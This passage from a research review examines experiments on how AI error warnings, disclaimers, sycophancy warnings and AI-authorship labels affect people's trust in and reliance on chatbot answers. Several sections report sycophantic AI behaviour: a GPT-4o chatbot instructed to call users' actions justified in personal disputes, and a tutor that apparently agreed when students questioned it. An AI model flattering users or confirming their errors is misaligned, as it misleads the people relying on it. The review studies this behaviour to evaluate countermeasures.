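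A general impression is weak evidence of what people infer from an answer. Someone who had seen the notice might rate ChatAI's credibility at 4 instead of 5 and still assume that it had mentioned every important risk of nanoparticles. The researchers didn't ask about risks that the chat left out, so the ratings don't measure whether the notice weakened that assumption.

A notice could also change what users infer from an output without changing how credible they rate it. Henestrosa and Kimmerle cite 2018 research by Rader and colleagues, who found that explanations could make people more aware of how a system worked without necessarily changing whether they thought its output was correct. A good sampling disclosure should have a similar effect. It would give the man on warfarin no reason to rate his list of vegetables as less credible, so it would look useless on a credibility scale even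 if it had kept him from eating a dangerous meal of natto.

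## Experiments that measure what people do after a warning

General error warnings hardly changed people's ratings of a chatbot, but they could still change what people do with its answers. To test this, researchers have had an AI advise people and recorded whether they then changed an answer, a diagnosis or their view of a quarrel. Because people can overcorrect, it matters whether the advice they reject is wrong or right.

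### Right advice and wrong advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people in the United States to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. People first answered alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question, and on the LSAT questions people were equally likely to get either.

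One group read the advice unchanged. A second read the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the chatbot might not have full information about the reader's situation. A third saw red and pink highlighting on the words for which the model had lower confidence. The fourth read an argument that supported the answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

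Someone whose first answer matches the advice has no decision to make, so Bo and colleagues counted only disagreements. For the jars, they measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised number − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 400, reads advice of 600 and settles on 550 has moved three-quarters of the way to the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.75. In the table, a person follows advice about a jar if they move more than halfway to the advised number, and the advice is helpful if it was closer to the truth than their first guess.

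| Version of the advice | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT, the disclaimer seems to have worked as a warning should. People followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, so the gap between the two rates grew from 10 percentage points to 27. Highlighting made people follow both kinds of advice less often, and the gap grew only to 14 points.

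The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio of the two rates, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62. They report a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference about 4% of the time. But their p-values appear to count chance differences in only one direction, since groups with identical rates get about 0.5 rather than 1. Counting both directions would give about 0.08. This was also the only significant result among twelve comparisons of the ratio, and each LSAT percentage is based on roughly a hundred answers or fewer.

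For the jars, the disclaimer lowered reliance on helpful and unhelpful advice by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. If we take the percentages at face value, the disclaimer led to 6 fewer good decisions for every hundred pieces of helpful advice and 8 fewer bad ones for every hundred pieces of unhelpful advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the disclaimer is a net benefit only when less than about 57% of the advice is helpful. If a chatbot's advice were helpful 90% of the time, its users would make 5.4 fewer good decisions and 0.8 fewer bad ones per hundred pieces of advice, which would be a clear overcorrection.

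Even on the LSAT, the disclaimer did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. A person who rejects wrong advice usually keeps her own first answer, and first answers were right only 36% of the time.

Across all the groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. The disclaimer helped a little. Among people who followed the LSAT advice, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice. The disclaimer had no such effect for the jars.

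In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong LSAT advice less often. They found the advice less helpful, but not significantly less accurate. Bo and colleagues don't report that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, although Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for that claim.

Participants also couldn't verify the information, as the disclaimer reminded them to, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. They could only think again. They had also answered each question before seeing any advice, which many chatbot users don't do. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may make people more careful, so a disclaimer could have a different effect on someone who asks the chatbot straight away.

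### A tutor in a university course

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* showed people fixed text that they could not reply to. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a disclaimer in a real conversation, with 199 students on a database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The assignment earned bonus marks, so the students had a reason to care about the answer. They answered a question with five options, any number of which could be correct, and then revised their answers with the help of a tutor built on GPT-4. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a caution about its limitations.

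The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the caution lost 0.05 marks, and the others lost 0.14. Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers improved performance, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a benefit of anywhere from zero to almost a fifth of a mark. Students who saw the caution also changed fewer parts of their answers, an average of 1.04 compared with 1.26, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.19).

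The tutor misled students so often that anything that made them ignore it would probably have raised their marks. The experiment therefore can't show whether the caution helped them recognise bad advice. The instruction to add a caution could also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies, which a fixed line on the screen would not do.

The caution may have affected how students used the tutor. Those who saw it wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because they explained more of their own thinking. One of them tried to verify the tutor's first answer by challenging it with follow-up questions, but this relied on the same source that made the mistake. The researchers suspect that the tutor tended to agree when a student asked something like "is option C correct?", so a student who checked this way might have had an error confirmed.

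The same experiment tested statements about the tutor's purpose. Before using the tutor, one group read its full system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation. Another group read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and a third read an unrelated text. Like a sampling disclosure, the first two texts concern how the tutor was supposed to choose what to say. But they present the tutor as trying to teach, so they should strengthen the pedagogical assumption.

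The descriptions raised expectations. Ratings of how helpful such a tutor would be rose by 0.36 points after students read about its purpose, compared with 0.03 after the unrelated text. Once students had used the tutor, the ratings fell by 1.28 points in the first two groups and 0.83 in the third. An accurate description of a tutor's purpose can therefore still mislead students about how well it works. Neither description changed how many parts of the answer students revised, but fewer students who read the full prompt pasted the question straight into the chat, and their confidence rose less than that of students who read the unrelated text.

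In their comments, several students asked for citations or a confidence percentage for each answer. Some didn't want to be responsible for checking at all. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", whereas a standard warning makes the reader responsible for them.

### ChatGPT's own warning

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and, for each, chose between two diagnoses that both fitted the symptoms. The student then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other diagnosis, with or without the warning, and could switch.

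Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it, but the experiment was too small to show that the warning has no effect. The data are compatible with any effect from roughly halving the odds of switching to multiplying them by more than two and a half. By a rough conversion, the true rate with a warning could be as low as 8% or as high as 32%.

The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments of this type. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already found ChatGPT so lacking in credibility that a warning could hardly lower their opinion further. In the LSAT experiment, people without a disclaimer followed even wrong advice more than half the time, so a warning had much more room to reduce reliance. Because the medical cases had no single right diagnosis, a student who switched diagnoses was not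 necessarily making a mistake.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same ChatGPT warning on a text meant to mislead. Their first experiment, with 603 American adults, used a one-sided article ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some people saw the warning after the article. Everyone then did a word puzzle, rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the theory and reported how much they trusted AI-generated information. The agreement ratings measure judgments rather than decisions, but they do show whether the article influenced people's reasoning.

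The article made people more favourable to the theory than an unrelated article did, and the warning did not significantly change this. Spearing and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their results were 5.8 times as probable with no effect of the warning on reasoning as with one. This is moderate evidence for no effect, but with only about a hundred people in each group, a difference of around 0.3 standard deviations is still possible. For trust in AI, the factor was 1.6, which is hardly evidence either way.

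Before the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their views about as much as it did without the passage (the Bayes factor for no effect on reasoning was 5.7). Spearing and colleagues suspect that people who became suspicious still didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument.

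They tested this explanation in a second experiment with 620 people and a new article that contained invented experts and statistics. Some people read a longer passage about AI's failings before the article. Others read a 77-word correction afterwards. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The passage reduced it by 0.25, which wasn't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two reductions. People who read both were influenced least, and their views did not differ significantly from those of people who had read only a few neutral sentences about economics.

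These results fit the idea that general warnings are hard to act on, but they don't show that warnings about a source are useless. The longer passage may well have had a small effect that the experiment could not detect reliably, and it seems to have added to the correction's effect.

### Warning people about flattery

A chatbot's opinion about a personal dispute is harder to check than a statistic. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about chatbots that side with the user in such disputes. In a live chat, each of the 2,610 participants sent eight messages about a real dispute they had been through, for instance over excluding somebody or interfering in another person's business. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally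 acceptable".

All participants talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a notice that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same notice plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, people rated the chatbot and said whether they thought they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows Cohen's d for each banner compared with no banner. For the last two measures, the range of effects compatible with the data is in brackets.

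| Measure | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
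| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Most participants probably realised they were talking to an AI, in which case the label gave them no new information. Both flattery warnings significantly lowered the four ratings of the chatbot in the table, but every effect was below 0.2, the threshold for a small effect.

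None of the banners significantly changed whether people thought they had been in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence. They worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection, because people would think less of the chatbot but still accept its version of events.

This is the largest experiment on the question so far, but it doesn't fully establish the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to treat a warning as having no meaningful effect on influence only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The AI label and the warning about harms pass this test for willingness to repair. The shorter flattery warning fails it on both measures of influence, since the data are consistent with a drop of 0.19 in people's belief that they were in the right and a rise of 0.17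 in their willingness to repair. The warning about harms also fails it for that belief.

Some of the estimated effects on perception and influence are also close together. The flattery warning lowered objectivity ratings by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ, and Ibrahim and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. The strongest evidence for a gap between perception and influence comes from the warning about harms, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 but left willingness to repair almost unchanged.

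### How influence could survive a warning

The flattery warning is closer to a sampling disclosure than the other notices researchers have tested on a live chatbot, because it concerns how the chatbot picks what to say. A user who makes the pedagogical assumption will think the chatbot would have told her if she had behaved badly. The warning gives her a reason to drop that inference.

But dropping it may not change her mind about the quarrel. Suppose, using invented figures, that she begins 60% sure she was in the right. She thinks a fair adviser would side with her 80% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong, so when the chatbot agrees, she becomes 80% sure. If the warning persuades her that the chatbot flatters people half the time, her estimate should be about 68%. If she becomes certain that it always flatters, she should go back to 60%. Even a warning she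 fully believes can only undo what the chatbot's agreement added. To go below 60%, she would have to hear something new, such as her sister's side of the story.

The warning should therefore have little effect on people who went into the chat already sure of themselves. Researchers could test this by asking for people's views before and after the chat. They could also include a group that talks to an impartial chatbot, to measure how much the flattery influenced people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict, but their own experiment did not include an impartial chatbot.

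They suggest three other explanations. The first is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. Neither flattery warning significantly changed how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared for them, which fits this explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Chan and Sengupta (2010), who found that flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. An experimenter could test this with two chatbots that both take the user's side, one in a warm tone and the other in a flat one. If feelings are responsible, the flat chatbot should influence people less, and a warning should work better on those who use it.

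People may also believe the warning but think it applies to somebody else. Psychologists have often found that people expect a bias to affect others more than themselves. An experiment could replace the general warning with a banner stating that the chatbot has agreed with everything the user has said so far. If this banner made users less sure they were in the right and the general warning didn't, a likely reason would be that users thought the general warning didn't apply to them.

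Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may make people feel that they understand how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more. An experimenter could test this by asking each user what the chatbot would tell the other person in the quarrel. A user who understood the warning would predict that the chatbot would take that person's side too. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, the chatbot should most influence people who feel that they understand it but get this prediction wrong.

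The evidence from political conversations is mixed. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. But in a preregistered survey experiment in the United States, people read messages about possible bias in language models before a short conversation with ChatGPT, and the strongest message made the conversation 28% less persuasive. The data are compatible with a reduction of 16% to 40%, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. A warning about bias may be easier to use than a warning about flattery, because a user who thinks a chatbot favours the other side knows which of its claims to discount. But those claims may be true, and the researchers who ran the survey experiment were concerned that such suspicion could make chatbots less able to correct misconceptions.

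### What happens between a warning and a decision

Most of these experiments record people's final decisions or judgments but reveal little about how they reached them. This is typical of the field. Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies of how people handle wrong AI answers by whether the studies examined skepticism, verification or reliance. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism. None examined all three.

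An experiment that records only how often people follow advice can't show whether a warning led them to look up doubtful claims or to reject a few answers without checking. Comparing reliance on right and wrong advice, as in the LSAT experiment, helps but still doesn't show whether anyone checked.

Blanchard and colleagues also conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. Only three of the 18 studies tested such warnings: the LSAT experiment, the trial with medical students and the experiments on trickle-down economics. Their results range from a possible improvement in judgment to no detectable effect, and all three used fairly small groups. The evidence that general warnings do little is therefore weaker than the conclusion suggests, although nobody has shown a large and reliable benefit.

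Among students in the medical trial who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.059), but it could mean that the warning made some students think harder without changing their decision, an effect that more detailed measurements might detect.

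Researchers can also observe checking directly. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues logged how 77 people used a chatbot that sometimes gave planted misinformation. Those who over-relied on it were more likely to paste whole paragraphs and to skip understanding the task first. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it, which suggests they doubted it but did not successfully verify it.

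Outside the laboratory, people also seem to skip verification even when the stakes are high. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Many of the people responsible had presumably seen a warning that AI can make mistakes. But the database can't include lawyers who read the same warning, checked a citation and deleted it before filing because the case didn't exist.

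## Experiments with labels that say a text is AI-generated

The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect, which may be because anyone who types a question into ChatGPT already knows that a machine will answer. People who read a news article or a social media post often can't tell who or what wrote it, so an AI label can give them new information.

Researchers isolate the effect of an AI label by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Some readers are told that an AI wrote it, others that a human did, and sometimes a third group sees no author. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be responsible. Comparing an AI label with a human label gives the sharpest contrast, but comparing it with no label comes closer to measuring what a labelling law would change, since texts by humans would usually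 go unlabelled.

Readers can be right to rate a labelled text lower. Suppose 95% of the human-written health articles on a website are accurate, compared with 90% of the AI-written ones. A reader who can't check an article should be slightly less confident in it when she sees an AI label, even if that article is accurate. She overcorrects if her confidence falls to 70%, or if it falls at all when the site's AI articles are as accurate as the others.

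Most experiments can show whether a label lowers the ratings of an accurate text, even though they don't establish how reliable AI texts are in general.

### A chatbot or a professor

In February 2024 the sunscreen researchers ran a second experiment, with 1,059 German adults. Everyone read the same correct information about nanoparticles, half as a chat with ChatAI and half as an answer from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", on a service called Science Chat. The researchers expected the chatbot to score higher, because people may assume that machines are free of human bias.

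Readers rated the chatbot lower than the scientist on average, both for trustworthiness (5.11 compared with 5.64 out of 7) and for credibility (4.96 compared with 5.38). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, Cohen's d is about 0.5 for trustworthiness and 0.3 for credibility. Readers also considered the scientist more objective. The error warning in the first experiment had a much smaller effect on trustworthiness, with a Cohen's f of 0.07 compared with 0.31 here.

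We can't tell whether the chatbot lowered the credibility ratings or the professor's title raised them, because every reader saw one or the other. An anonymous human author might have scored no better than ChatAI. The gap may therefore not be overcorrection, even though the information was correct whoever supplied it.

The way the text appeared also affected the ratings, though it has no bearing on accuracy. Some readers saw it arrive bit by bit, with typing indicators, and others saw it all at once. Readers rated the gradual text as more objective, and the difference was about as large as the one between the scientist and the chatbot.

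### Small effects across many experiments

Other experiments have compared AI authors with human authors who weren't described as professors. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), who also ran the experiments with longer notices, showed 734 people a science article written by GPT. People who thought an AI had written it found the article (d = 0.36) and its source (d = 0.24) less credible than people who thought a human had.

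Not every experiment finds such a penalty. Waddell (2026), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, considered whether earlier results disagreed because some participants forget who the stated author was or because some stories are more polarising. The experiment had 820 participants and varied the stated author and the type of story. The stated author made no significant difference to most ratings.

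A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, so it can detect effects that are too small to show up in a single study. An early one, *Automated Journalism*, covered 12 studies with 4,473 participants and found no difference in credibility between automated and human-written news, although people seemed to give higher ratings simply because they believed a human was the author. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility. More recently, Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and also found a small negative effect, on the credibility of both the message and its source.

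However, in 2026 researchers reviewed 47 studies without pooling the numbers and found no consistent penalty. Most of the results they could extract showed no difference. This doesn't contradict the meta-analyses, because a study with 100 readers per group would detect a true d of 0.15 less than one time in five.

The meta-analyses disagree about mislabelled texts. Kim and colleagues found that an AI label reduced credibility more when a human had written the article. Wang and Huang, who measured readers' evaluations of the news separately from credibility, found that the label lowered those evaluations more when a machine had written it. The two results concern different ratings, though, and studies that use human-written articles may also differ from the others in topic or age.

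### True and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested AI labels on true and false texts in two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Each headline had a human-written version and a ChatGPT version. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they would be to share them, both from 1 to 6. The table combines the two ratings and compares each label with no label.

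| Label | Average change in rating | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" on an AI-written headline | −0.17 | −0.29 to −0.04 |
| "AI" on a human-written headline | −0.18 | −0.31 to −0.06 |
| "False" on a false headline | −0.56 | −0.70 to −0.42 |

The "AI-generated" label had less than a third of the effect of the "false" label, so readers evidently didn't treat the two as equivalent. Without any labels, people already rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The AI label did little to widen that gap because it lowered the ratings of both by similar amounts.

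With the true headlines, readers overcorrected unless AI headlines are less reliable in general. The experiment gives no evidence that they are, because ChatGPT wrote its headlines from the same articles as the human versions. Readers who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's versions by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

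Earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues had similar results. According to Boston University's *Do People Believe Generative AI?*, they showed 4,034 Americans real news items and attributed each to a human or an AI reporter. Altay and Gilardi report that the AI attribution lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each person saw only one kind of reporter, and by 3.6 points when each person saw both. People who see both probably compare them, so experiments that mix labels may exaggerate the effect of a label seen on its own. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) likewise found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

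One experiment in China had a very different result. In spring 2024, 433 people read eight posts about health and food safety in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote four accurate posts and four misleading ones. Some of the posts had a red warning above them that the content was AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, but it raised the credibility of misleading ones, by about 0.7 points if the published coefficients have their usual meaning.

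The researchers suggest that the label made false claims seem objective and good explanations seem cold. They also mention that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China, but a favourable attitude should have raised ratings of the accurate posts too. Alternatively, the label may have made readers less sure of their own judgment, which would move all their ratings towards the middle. The researchers had picked accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and misleading ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so this shift would lower ratings of the first group and raise ratings of the second. Under either explanation, the label would make readers worse at telling accurate posts from misleading ones. But the study used only four posts of each kind, and Altay and Gilardi found no such increase for false headlines, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

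*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a field experiment at a Chinese high school, a simple AI label made students trust a social media bot more but trust news posts with AI-generated images less. The experiment is too small to rely on. It had 54 valid questionnaires across three groups, and about 18 students per group is enough to reliably detect only effects of nearly a full standard deviation. Chen and colleagues also tested many outcomes, so some of their significant results could easily be flukes. The more detailed label on the images combined an explanation of how AI makes images with advice to "carefully discern", so the results can't show which part mattered. The experiment is weak evidence that people want different things from a chat partner and a news source, though the idea is plausible.

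### Lower ratings and unchanged persuasion

Readers who rate a text lower may still believe what it says. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans gave their opinion of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message about it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. One group saw a label naming an expert AI model, another saw a label naming a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. Hedrih (2026) lists the four policy positions used in the study in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, including that colleges should pay their athletes salaries.

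The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 1.73 to an increase of 1.96. At the low end of that range, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the messages' influence. The earlier warning about political bias in ChatGPT removed 28%, which suggests that people respond more when told which way a source might be biased.

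Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points relative to the human label, but this difference was not significant. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who doubted the labels, the difference grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063). Older participants also reacted about 3 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. It is therefore quite possible that labeling a message as AI-written makes it slightly less persuasive than attributing it to a human expert.

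The conditions may also have favoured the AI. The label described it as an expert, which a standard "AI-generated" label doesn't do. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that such arguments may seem convincing regardless of who makes them. A label might weaken a personal story more, because readers would learn that the story didn't happen to anyone.

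Together with the headline experiments, these results suggest that a label may lower the ratings of an accurate text without reducing its influence. Gallegos and colleagues didn't find this pattern themselves, because their labels made no significant difference to accuracy ratings either. But they could have missed a drop as small as the one in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, where the label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI headlines by only 2 to 4 points. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points out of 100 in support for a policy.

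In a pair of survey experiments on misleading AI-generated images, labels of every kind made the images less credible, but the words "AI-generated" had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with the images. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research review, describes a similar result for advice. Readers who learned that an AI had written the advice thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

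The same review describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said that an AI had written them, especially if the alternative was a human expert. People may still be moved by an argument they judge unpersuasive, so this result isn't direct evidence against the pattern. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of political content didn't necessarily match its effect on opinions. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human communicators equally persuasive overall. But its average includes perceptions as well as attitudes and behaviour, so it can't show whether a label affects one more than another.

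A proper test would measure both perceived accuracy and persuasion in the same people. Participants would state their view, read an accurate or a misleading text with or without an AI label, rate its accuracy and state their view again. If the label lowered the accuracy ratings of both texts but left their influence unchanged, it would not have protected readers from the misleading one. By a rough calculation from Gallegos and colleagues' results, such a test would need three to four times as many participants as theirs to rule out even a 10% reduction in persuasion.

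### Texts without a label

Labels could also change how readers judge unlabelled texts. Researchers who study fact-checking have found an "implied truth effect", in which labelling some false stories as false makes the unlabelled false ones seem more believable. Readers probably assume that someone checked those stories and found nothing wrong.

A rational reader should react much less to a missing AI label than to a missing "false" label, because a missing AI label is evidence about accuracy only to the extent that AI and human texts differ in accuracy. Suppose that half of the headlines on a site are AI-written, and that 60% of those and 70% of the human-written ones are true. Without labels, a headline has a 65% chance of being true. If the site labels 80% of its AI headlines, an unlabelled headline is probably human-written, and its chance of being true rises to 68%. If the site instead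 labels 80% of its false headlines as "false", the chance for an unlabelled one rises to 90%.

Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling only some AI-written headlines makes readers rate the unlabelled ones more highly. In one condition of their first experiment, half of the AI-written headlines had a label, and readers' ratings of the other half were not significantly higher than those given by people who saw no labels. Similar comparisons in that experiment have a margin of error of a little over a tenth of a point, so the experiment could have missed a small increase.

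Their second experiment is a weaker test than it looks. Ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by only 0.04 points when other headlines were labelled, and the data are compatible with a rise of at most 0.11. But everyone, including the group that saw no labels, had read beforehand that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. Both groups therefore had good reason to think that unlabelled headlines were human-written, and little reason to rate them differently.

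Exposure to AI labels didn't lower trust in news or journalists in either experiment. But the participants saw at most 16 headlines, and people who see labels every day for a year may form firmer ideas about what a missing label means. Those ideas could be wrong, because the European rules don't require labels on some AI-written articles that a human has reviewed.

### What readers assume about selection

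Readers who see an AI label have to guess how the writer chose what to include. Altay and Gilardi asked people how much they agreed with statements about what "AI-generated" means, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.11 for "AI wrote the whole article" but only 3.29 for "AI selected the topic of the article", below the neutral point of 4. They conclude that readers assume full automation, but given the lower rating, most respondents probably still imagined a person choosing the topic. Readers who imagine an editor behind the text have a reason to keep assuming that it is meant to inform them.

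The label's effect depended on how it was explained. It had no significant effect on ratings among participants who read that a journalist had picked the topic and that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Among those who read that AI had picked the topic and written everything, ratings fell by 0.08 points, close to the drop of 0.10 among people who got no explanation. Readers therefore respond to information about how a text was produced, but the experiment can't isolate the role of selection because the explanations differed in who picked the topic, who supplied the sources and how much the AI wrote. Altay and Gilardi think the deciding factor was whether AI wrote the whole article.

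Altay and Gilardi describe a study by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy. This effect was much smaller when readers also saw a list of the sources the AI had used. Such a list is a partial sampling disclosure because it shows where the material came from but not what the AI left out.

The labels in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment omitted the most important fact about selection, that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to persuade the reader. A one-sided message leaves out the best arguments against its position. Readers who took it for an expert's balanced assessment would assume no such arguments existed, whether they thought the expert was a human or an AI. This might be one reason the label made so little difference. An experimenter could test this by adding a notice such as "We asked the AI for arguments on one side only" and seeing whether opinions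 moved less.

Researchers have asked whether people find labelled texts accurate and would share them, but apparently not what readers infer from what a text leaves out. An experimenter could show people the list of kale, spinach and broccoli, with or without an AI label, and ask how likely it is that kale and natto, which isn't on the list, are rich in vitamin K. If the label lowered estimates for kale, that would suggest it made people doubt the AI's accuracy. If it raised estimates for natto, that would suggest it weakened the pedagogical assumption.

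## Experiments with warnings tied to a particular answer

The experiments on general warnings found that they do little, but don't show whether a warning about a particular answer would do more. Suppose again that a chatbot gives ten answers, two of them wrong. The table shows what a reader could learn from a warning, depending on where it appears.

| Where the warning appears | Right answers among those with the warning | Right answers among those without it |
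|---|---|---|
| On all ten | 8 of 10 (80%) | There are none |
| On five picked at random (average result) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| On three, including one wrong answer | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| On three, including both wrong answers | 1 of 3 (33%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Only the warnings in the last two rows help a reader decide which answers to doubt. Targeted warnings don't always work in practice, though. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in LSAT advice, people followed the advice less often whether it was right or wrong.

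### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, and a fourth group had no AI. One of the three AI groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began by expressing uncertainty, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). All participants could search the internet.

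The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubts contained no information about accuracy, as in the second row of the table above. Even so, people who saw first-person doubts agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only plain answers (75% compared with 81%) and gave more correct answers (73% compared with 64%). Impersonal doubts had smaller effects that weren't significant. Neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two wordings, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than impersonal wording.

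An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the estimated share of people whose final answer matched the AI's.

| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% |
| Plain answers only | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answer without a doubt | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answer with a doubt | 89% | 48% |
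| Impersonal group, answer without a doubt | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a doubt | 83% | 52% |

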